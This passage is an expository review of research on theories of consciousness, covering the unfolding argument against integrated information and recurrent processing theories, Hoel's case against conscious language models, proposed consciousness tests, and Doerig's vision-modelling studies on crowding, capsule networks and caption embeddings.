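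The square was most useful at intermediate noise levels. When every pixel outside the window was black, the window was obvious and the agent hardly needed the square. The researchers had also made the task easier by supplying a square of the right size in the right starting place, with only three possible moves. They want to know whether a similar model emerges in a resource without this structure.

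The experiment shows that tracking attention can help a system control it, but it doesn't test for consciousness. Doerig and colleagues noted in 2020 that Graziano's theory requires a model of what attention is, not only of where it points. The square tracks only where attention points. If a theorist dropped that requirement, this very simple agent would seem to qualify as conscious, and the small-network problem would return.

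### Do the criteria presuppose functionalism?

In *Criteria for empirical theories of consciousness should focus on the explanatory power* (2021), Fahrenfort and van Gaal objected that most of the criteria are not neutral between theories, because they focus on whether systems are functionally equivalent. They argued that empirical theories of consciousness are about mechanisms, so functional equivalence is the wrong standard for choosing between them.

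Doerig and colleagues had already addressed this worry in their 2020 paper. They wrote that their criteria are closely linked to behaviour because any theory that claims empirical support, functionalist or not, has to explain data such as reports in masking experiments. In their response to the commentaries, they noted broad agreement that a theory needs an unconscious alternative. The other criteria were controversial, and the strongest disagreement was over whether first-person experience contains information that reports leave out.

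Their defence works for the first criterion, since a supporter of RPT can use masking data as readily as a functionalist can. It works less well for the unfolding criterion. Someone who thinks the mechanism matters will not accept that two systems that give the same reports must be alike in consciousness, and the criterion puts the burden of proof on that person.

Paßler and Doerig (2024), in *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context*, criticise IIT in a way that doesn't require an unfolded brain. They examine the idea that relations between experiences mirror relations between brain states. People judge blue to be more like purple than orange, and from many such judgements researchers can arrange colours in a ring. If something in the brain mirrors that ring, Paßler and Doerig argue, it must also shape the judgements, or the judgements would be no guide to it.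 They propose four criteria for identifying it:

- **Sensitivity:** Changes in the structure must affect later processing. The physical layout of neurons fails, because moving a neuron while keeping all its connections would make no difference.
- **Organization:** The effects must be systematic, so that small changes in the structure make small differences to content.
- **Exploitation:** Later processing must actually use the relations. Activity in the visual area V4 matches the colour ring well, but if the next stage picks out only the strongest signal, orange becomes as different from red as it is from blue.
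- **Contextualization:** The structure's role in the wider system must settle what it represents. Colour has a red–green and a blue–yellow dimension, while emotion has one from bad to good and one from calm to excited. The two spaces could have the same shape.

The kind of causal structure IIT describes fails the organization criterion. Inhibiting a neuron that is already silent changes what the system could do, and therefore its causal structure, but doesn't affect current processing or reports. Albantakis treats the contribution of silent neurons as a testable prediction of IIT. Paßler and Doerig conclude that the theory's structures can change while the reports researchers use to study experience stay the same. Patterns of activity can meet all four criteria in the right context. But the criteria are for finding what underlies particular experiences in creatures that can make similarity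 judgements, and they don't settle whether an animal or machine has any experiences.

### What unfolding implies for machines

According to IIT, conventional computers are very poor candidates for consciousness, whatever software they run. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison by Findlay and colleagues between a recurrent network of four units and a 117-unit computer that exactly reproduces its output. The network's φ is about 391, and the computer's is below 6. By the same reasoning, a perfect simulation of a human brain on an ordinary computer would not have the brain's experiences.

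Doerig and colleagues assess theories of consciousness rather than machines, so any conclusions about machines are inferences from their argument. If the unfolding argument succeeds, neither a lack of loops nor a low φ is a scientific reason to deny that a machine is conscious. This removes one common objection to machine consciousness, but it is not evidence that any machine is conscious. A functionalist can still deny that a machine is conscious if it lacks the right functions.

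The argument is also about systems that match a conscious person in every possible experiment, which present AI systems do not. A language model can write fluently about binocular rivalry, but it has no eyes, so an experimenter cannot show a different picture to each one. Since the model's input-output function differs from a person's, the argument gives no reason to treat its reports like a person's.

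### Hoel's case against conscious language models

Hoel uses substitution, the more general form of unfolding, to argue that current language models are not conscious. He compares three systems that give the same responses to the same prompts: a language model, a network with a single very wide middle layer, and a lookup table that lists a response for every prompt. The table has no memory and almost no internal activity, so the only basis a theory could have for attributing consciousness to the table is its input-output function. Such a theory would be trivial, because observers judge whether a system is conscious from that same function.

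A non-trivial theory would therefore have to link consciousness to something that the language model has and the table lacks, such as many layers. But replacing the model with the table would remove that feature without changing any response, which refutes the theory by the substitution argument. He concludes that no falsifiable, non-trivial theory could imply that language models are conscious.

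To conclude further that language models are not conscious, he has to assume that trivial theories are false, and he states this assumption openly. Without it, he can conclude only that science could not informatively attribute consciousness to a language model. That would be an important limit on science, but the model might still be conscious.

Hoel gives two reasons for thinking that the same argument does not apply to humans. Known methods could in principle turn a language model into a lookup table, whereas it is unclear whether a human has a well-defined input-output function to copy. People also learn continually, which a fixed table cannot do. The software running a deployed language model feeds it the whole conversation again at each turn, which makes the model seem to learn as the conversation goes on. Given the same transcript, the model assigns the same probabilities to possible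 next words.

This defence is vulnerable in its treatment of history. Hoel excludes a table that takes a person's entire past as its input, because that changes the input-output function. But such a table would still give the same reports, and elsewhere he treats that as enough for a substitution. He also argues that learning theories are not trivial, because a brain can change before its behaviour does. In that case, two systems give the same reports while the theory makes different predictions about them, and he objects to other theories for the same reason. He could reply that later tests would reveal the learning, but he acknowledges that he has not ruled out every substitute for a learning system.

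Hoel treats continual learning as necessary but not sufficient for consciousness, so adding a small learning module would not necessarily make a language model conscious. His argument also does not settle whether models are conscious during training.

### Testing without an agreed theory

Another approach is to develop tests before anyone knows which theory is right. *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond* (Bayne, Seth and colleagues, 2024) sets out a plan for doing so. In one existing test, researchers ask an unresponsive patient to imagine playing tennis or walking through their home, and look for the brain activity that healthy people show when they imagine the same thing. In another, they give the patient pleasant and unpleasant smells and measure changes in sniffing.

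Bayne and colleagues classify tests by the population they apply to, how rarely they give false positives, how rarely they miss real consciousness, and how much confidence these estimates deserve. A test's reliability can vary between populations. Following a command is good evidence of consciousness in a patient, but is not plausible evidence of it in an AI system.

Checking a new test is difficult because nobody has an independent way to tell who is conscious. Researchers can argue that a test is a variant of one they already trust, but that does not justify using it on a very different population. They can appeal to a theory, but at least 22 are serious contenders, and most were designed for adult humans. The difficulty with relying on a theory is close to the other-systems problem. Researchers also risk circular reasoning if they use a theory to justify a test and then use the test to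 support the theory.

The authors prefer to treat consciousness as a natural kind, a category with a shared underlying nature, like heat. Early thermometers had to agree with people's sense of hot and cold, but once scientists understood temperature better, they could use thermometers to correct that sense. Similarly, researchers would first compare several tests in healthy adults, who can report their experience. They would then try the tests on populations similar to them, such as infants or unresponsive patients, revise their confidence according to how well the results agree, and move on to less similar ones. AI systems would come late.

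In *To test the boundaries of consciousness, study animals*, Brown, Paul and Birch argue that the first phase should include a wide range of animals. Researchers can apply many tests to many species, which makes it easier to see which results cluster together. The original proposal left out nearly all the tests that animal researchers use, including those for planning, weighing feelings in decisions, and dream-like sleep. Brown and colleagues also question a chart that rated one measure of brain complexity as potentially applicable to AI but not to birds.

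In *Animals and the iterative natural kind strategy*, Bayne, Seth and colleagues replied that they had never meant to leave animals until last, and had counted our close relatives among the nearby populations. They still think healthy adults must come first. Researchers associate rapid-eye-movement sleep with experience, for example, only because people woken from it report dreams. This is a good reason to start with humans, but it does not show that unresponsive patients should come before octopuses. An octopus can learn, choose and explore, which gives researchers much more behaviour to test.

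Others have combined many theories to estimate the chance that a system is conscious. In *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) used 13 perspectives on consciousness and 206 indicators, ranging from whether a system is carbon-based to how well it solves visual puzzles. Experts judged which indicators each system had and how plausible each perspective was. The evidence counted against consciousness in language models from 2024, but not decisively. It counted much more heavily against consciousness in ELIZA, a simple early chatbot, and strongly favoured consciousness in chickens. Shiller and colleagues urge caution about the exact probabilities, and their results may not apply to newer models.

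Chandaria and colleagues also examined more recent evidence about what happens inside language models. In one experiment, Jack Lindsey inserted the internal activity pattern for a known concept into a model and asked whether it noticed anything. Some Claude models could sometimes detect and name the concept. This is better evidence of self-monitoring than an unprompted claim to be conscious, because the experimenter knows the right answer, but it does not show that the model experiences anything.

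Their estimates for current language models, which are illustrative rather than measured, run from below 0.01 to about 0.8. The estimates vary widely with how people read the evidence and whether they think consciousness depends on behaviour, computation, physical causal structure, or a living body and its surroundings. Someone persuaded by the unfolding argument would give less weight to causal structure. Their estimate might rise if they gave more weight to computation instead, but not if they concluded that consciousness requires a living body.

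## Experiments on human vision and neural-network models of the brain

According to the unfolding argument, some feedforward network could reproduce any report a person gives. In his vision experiments, Doerig tested feedforward networks that engineers had built and trained, and the networks failed to match people on a task with two short lines.

### Crowding and uncrowding

The two lines form a vernier, with one vertical bar above the other and a small sideways offset between them. Observers say whether the offset is to the left or the right. Mauro Manassi, Herzog and colleagues presented verniers away from the centre of gaze and measured the smallest offset that people could judge correctly 75% of the time. A square around the vernier made the task much harder, an effect called crowding. Adding more squares in a row restored performance almost to its original level, which is called uncrowding.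 Performance fell again when stars replaced some of the squares. Shapes as far as 8.5 degrees of visual angle from the vernier can affect performance, although the vernier covers less than a tenth of a degree.

Uncrowding is hard to explain if each stage of vision only pools signals from a small neighbourhood in the stage before. Once the signal from the vernier has mixed with the signal from the square, further squares should just add interference. But intuition is unreliable for networks with millions of connections, so Doerig, Bornet and colleagues (2020) tested three in *Crowding reveals fundamental differences in local vs. global processing*. Two were AlexNet and ResNet50, feedforward networks trained to classify photographs. The third was a version of ResNet50 that Robert Geirhos and colleagues had trained on pictures with swapped textures, such as a cat with elephant skin, to make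 it rely on shape.

The researchers kept the networks unchanged and trained a small decoder on each layer's activity to tell left offsets from right ones. The vernier and the other shapes appeared side by side in the training images, but in the test images the shapes surrounded the vernier in 72 arrangements, with 6,400 trials each.

A single surrounding shape lowered AlexNet's accuracy, and adding more of the same shape lowered it further or left it unchanged. Accuracy depended on the kind and number of shapes but not on their arrangement. Both versions of ResNet50 gave similar results, except that a single diamond pushed the decoder below chance. Information about the offset had therefore survived, but it led the decoder to the wrong answer more often than guessing would. Adding more diamonds moved accuracy back towards chance, which means that less of this information was left.

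The researchers then covered small parts of each image with noise to see which parts affected the decoder's answer. Only the area around the vernier did. They concluded that the architecture caused the failure and that different training would not fix it. Testing three networks cannot establish this for every feedforward design, but a later test makes it more plausible. According to *Global information processing in feedforward deep networks*, CLIP models, trained on about 400 million images paired with text, also fail to show human-like uncrowding.

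### Networks that group shapes

Doerig proposes that people first sort the display into groups, and that only items in the same group interfere with each other. A row of identical squares forms its own group, so it doesn't interfere with the vernier. Doerig, Schmittwilken and colleagues (2020) tested this idea in a network with a built-in grouping process in *Capsule networks as recurrent models of grouping and segmentation*.

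A capsule is a set of units that represent one thing and its properties, such as a rectangle and its tilt. Lower capsules predict what the higher capsules should represent. A tilted triangle and a tilted rectangle, for example, might form a boat or a house. If their tilts agree as parts of a boat but conflict as parts of a house, the network strengthens its representation of the boat and suppresses that of the house. It repeats this process, called routing by agreement, several times.

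The researchers trained ten capsule networks on verniers alone and on groups of one, three or five identical shapes, but never on a vernier and a shape together. In the test, one shape surrounding the vernier impaired the networks' performance at identifying its offset, and five identical shapes restored it. Alternating shapes usually did not restore it. In the few exceptions, the networks seemed to have confused two shapes, such as diamonds and stars, and so treated the mixed row as a single group.

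To check that the training was not responsible, the researchers replaced the capsule layers with three alternatives that had the same number of units. One was feedforward, one had loops within its last layer, and one had loops from the last layer back to the layer below. All three learned the training task, but none produced uncrowding. Adding loops was therefore not enough, and what the loops did also mattered.

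A second experiment measured how long grouping takes. Five observers judged a vernier between two vertical lines or between two drawings of cuboids, whose inner edges were the same two lines. The display lasted from 20 to 640 milliseconds. Both kinds of flanker caused crowding in brief displays. As the displays became longer, performance improved much more with the cuboids than with the lines. When the researchers increased the number of routing steps in capsule networks from one to eight, the networks showed the same difference.

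This fits a slow recurrent process in people, but the experiment measured only their judgements, so it does not show which brain connections were responsible. The researchers also acknowledge that they taught the networks which shapes belong together. Ideally, a network would learn grouping from ordinary images, but routing by agreement took too much computation for that.

### Why brains have loops

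The capsule network shows how these findings fit with unfolding. An engineer could unfold its eight routing steps into a chain of eight identical stages, and this larger feedforward network would show the same uncrowding. Doerig and his co-authors' claim that feedforward networks cannot produce uncrowding can therefore hold only for the kinds of network they have in mind, which pool local signals. In the capsule paper, Doerig and colleagues attribute the advantage of loops partly to efficiency.

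The 2019 paper on unfolding already used efficiency to explain why brains have loops. A brain must fit inside a skull and run on limited energy, and Doerig and colleagues point out that a feedforward network generally needs many more neurons to do the same job. They allow for exceptions, such as image recognition. The same efficiency would explain why φ is high in awake brains.

Efficiency in this sense can't be the whole explanation, because the three alternatives in the capsule study had as many units as the capsule networks and still generalised differently. The theorems prove that a suitable feedforward network exists, but not that training will find it. A brain with limited experience may need an architecture that makes useful groupings easy to learn.

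The explanation undercuts one reason for linking loops to consciousness, since it accounts for the loops without appealing to experience, but it does not refute the link. A supporter of IIT can agree that evolution favoured loops because they save space and still hold that they brought consciousness with them.

### A challenge to local theories

Recurrent processing theory (RPT) is a local theory of consciousness. It holds that the right activity within sensory areas is enough for experience, given some background conditions, such as a working connection between the cortex and the thalamus. Its supporters usually place the relevant feedback between 100 and 150 milliseconds after a stimulus appears. In *A new empirical challenge for local theories of consciousness*, Michel and Doerig argue that the brain can hold a visual feature for much longer than that without the person seeing it.

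RPT can accommodate short delays. If a green disk replaces a red one after 20 milliseconds, people report one yellow disk, and feedback could be fast enough to combine the two colours. The evidence for longer delays comes mainly from an experiment by Leila Drissi-Daoudi, Doerig and Herzog. They presented vertical lines one after another in neighbouring positions, so observers saw a moving stream. If the first line had a vernier offset and the rest were straight, the offset seemed to travel along the whole stream, and observers could easily report its direction.

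When a later line had the opposite offset, the two offsets cancelled out. Observers could not report either one, even when the researchers told them where the verniers would be and asked them to look for each. This happened at gaps of up to 290 milliseconds in all observers and up to 450 milliseconds in half of them. The researchers had set each offset so that people judged it correctly about 75% of the time on its own. Adding the second offset reduced performance to 50%, the level expected from guessing.

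The first vernier is visible when only straight lines follow, so according to RPT it must trigger feedback. A vernier that appears 400 milliseconds later comes too late to prevent that feedback. If the observers' reports are accurate, they did not see the first offset even though feedback occurred, so feedback in sensory areas is not sufficient for experience.

A supporter of RPT can reply that observers did briefly experience the first offset, but that the combined percept overwrote it before they could report it. Michel and Doerig accept that this is possible, but object that it would undermine RPT's own evidence. Lamme treats masked stimuli as unseen because attentive observers with no other task say they see nothing. If observers in the same position can have experiences they cannot report, masked stimuli might be conscious too, and the masking experiments would no longer link experience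 to feedback.

The objection is strong, but it depends on an inference about timing, because the experiment with the moving stream relied on judgements, not recordings of feedback. Supporters could also revise the theory so that only some later or more sustained feedback counts, but they would have to concede the estimate of 100 to 150 milliseconds. Global workspace theory may need adjusting as well, since its supporters usually place broadcasting at about 300 milliseconds.

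These data can count against RPT even if the unfolding argument succeeds, because they come from intact human brains. If the relevant kind of feedback can occur in those brains without experience, consciousness cannot consist of that feedback.

### Neural networks as a research programme

In the crowding studies, researchers treat one network's failure as a reason to build another. Doerig, Sommers and colleagues defend this approach in *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (2022), which appeared in *Nature Reviews Neuroscience* in 2023. They use "neuroconnectionism" to mean using artificial neural networks to model both behaviour and brain activity.

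Their defence draws on the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who thought scientists work within research programmes. Each programme has a hard core of assumptions that its members do not normally question, and a belt of more specific hypotheses that they test and replace. For example, when planets strayed from their predicted paths, astronomers kept Newton's laws and looked for an unseen planet. Lakatos judged a programme by its record over time, calling it progressive if it kept producing new predictions and some of them turned out to be right, and degenerating if it mostly repeated itself.

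The core of neuroconnectionism is a commitment to using artificial neural networks as a language for theories of the brain. On this view, perception and thought emerge from many simple units that could not perceive or think by themselves. The belt contains claims about particular networks, including how their units are connected, what they learn from, what goal they are trained to achieve, and how their connections change. Researchers can vary one of these and compare the result with data. Examples include the agent that learned to track its own attention and the capsule networks.

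Doerig and colleagues apply the idea to adversarial images, which contain small changes that fool a network but not a person. They conclude that current networks lack something that makes human vision robust, and treat the failure as a guide to better models rather than a reason to drop the networks as false models of vision.

Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues challenged much of this field in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. They argued that a network's success at predicting brain activity or human errors on a large set of photographs does not reveal which features it relies on, and that these can be quite different from the features people use. They also argued that the networks explain almost none of the findings from decades of psychological research, and that modellers should concentrate on experiments that change one variable at a time to test a hypothesis.

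Tal Golan and colleagues, including Doerig, replied in the same journal that deep neural networks are a language for expressing hypotheses, not a single hypothesis. The failures of particular networks are therefore evidence against those networks but do not refute the general approach.

The two sides agree on more than the exchange suggests. The crowding studies are the kind of controlled experiments that Bowers and colleagues want, and Doerig used them to show what popular networks get wrong. In *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision* (2021), Lonnqvist, Bornet and colleagues, including Doerig and Herzog, had already recommended concentrating on differences between networks and people. Golan and colleagues are right about the logic, but their reply doesn't address the complaint about evidence, because a high score on a set of photographs is still weak support for any particular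 network if many different networks can achieve it.

The appeal to Lakatos also bears on the unfolding argument, because if neuroconnectionists may protect their core from direct refutation, supporters of IIT could claim the same right. They could treat the identity of consciousness and integrated information as their core and predictions about human brains as the belt. Doerig could answer that neuroconnectionists do not use their core to decide that a system is unconscious when all its reports suggest otherwise. But the comparison weakens any objection to IIT that rests only on its central claim being untestable by itself. IIT's supporters would then have to show that the claim leads to new, successful predictions that rival theories would not have produced.

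### Brain responses and language-model embeddings

Doerig's largest modelling study concerns what the visual system extracts from everyday scenes. Earlier models mostly learned to name the objects in a picture, but people also perceive how the objects relate and what is happening. In *High-level visual representations in the human brain* (2025), Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues investigated whether a language model's representation of a caption could capture this richer information.

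The researchers used the Natural Scenes Dataset, a set of detailed brain scans of eight people. Over 30 to 40 sessions, each participant viewed 9,000 to 10,000 photographs up to three times each and said whether they had seen each one before. The photographs came from a public database in which each had captions by five other people. The researchers fed only the captions, not the photographs, to MPNet, a language model that turns a sentence into an embedding, here a list of 768 numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings. They then averaged the five embeddings for each photograph.

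They compared the embeddings with the scans in two ways:

- **Representational similarity analysis** needs no fitting. The researchers took 100 photographs at a time, which gives 4,950 pairs. For each pair, they calculated how different the two brain responses were in a given region, and how different the two embeddings were. A correlation between these two sets of differences means that scenes with similar captions tend to evoke similar activity.
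- **An encoding model** predicts the activity at each point in the brain as a weighted sum of the 768 numbers. The researchers fitted the weights on most of the photographs and tested them on 515 others that all eight participants had seen three times.

Both methods found a match across the higher visual areas. The encoding model predicted a participant's responses almost as well as the average of the other seven participants' responses did. Given new sentences describing people or places, it predicted more activity in the areas that earlier research had linked to each.

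The researchers then reversed the prediction, estimating the caption's embedding from a participant's brain activity. They searched 3.1 million existing captions for the closest match, which was often a good description of the photograph. Because the method picks an existing sentence, it recovers the gist of the scene and not any words in the participant's mind.

Embeddings of full captions matched brain activity better than embeddings of lists of the objects in the scene, the nouns or verbs alone, or an average of separate embeddings for each word. The combination of words therefore mattered, but grammar did not. Scrambling the word order barely changed the embeddings (a correlation of 0.91 with the originals), and they matched brain activity about as well.

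#### Networks trained on the embeddings

The researchers also trained recurrent networks to produce the caption embedding from the photograph, using about 48,000 images that no participant had seen. These networks matched the higher visual areas better than identical networks trained to name objects. They also matched these areas better than the embeddings they had learned to predict, probably because they kept some visual detail that captions leave out. Doerig and colleagues compared them with 13 other vision models, some trained on hundreds of millions of images. In three large visual regions, their networks performed significantly better than all 13, except for one model in one region.

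The embeddings reflect what MPNet had learned from a huge amount of text, so the small number of training images is less impressive than it sounds. The version of MPNet used had also been trained further, partly on captions from the same database, to give similar embeddings to different captions of the same scene.

*Semantic scene descriptions as an objective of human vision* (Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues, 2022), an early version of the study, used a different language model and also trained a network without loops. The network without loops predicted activity in the high-level areas as well as the recurrent network did, and fell behind only in the early visual cortex. A good match with high-level brain activity therefore does not indicate that a network works the way the brain does, even in something as basic as whether it has loops.

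#### What the match means

The participants may have been silently describing the photographs to themselves to help remember them, which would favour a model based on captions. Doerig and colleagues say they cannot fully rule this out. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because *Monkey See, Model Knew* reports that language models also predict visual activity in macaques, which have no language. Text and vision may match because both reflect regularities in the world, such as which things tend to occur together. Doerig and colleagues also interpret their result this way.

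They tried several language models and found no significant differences, but a later paper, *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026), finds that the choice of model does affect the match with the brain. It compares five models from a wider range, including some trained only to predict the next word. Machine-written captions often did better than the human ones used in earlier studies, and the models' middle layers did better than the last. The match therefore depends partly on choices that have little to do with the brain.

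None of this is evidence that language models are conscious. The participants saw every photograph clearly, so the study has no comparison between seen and unseen images, which is the first thing Doerig and colleagues require of a theory of consciousness. MPNet converts sentences into lists of numbers called embeddings, and people who had looked at the photographs wrote the sentences. Once the researchers had the embeddings, they no longer needed the model, because a spreadsheet of the same numbers would match the brain scans equally well.
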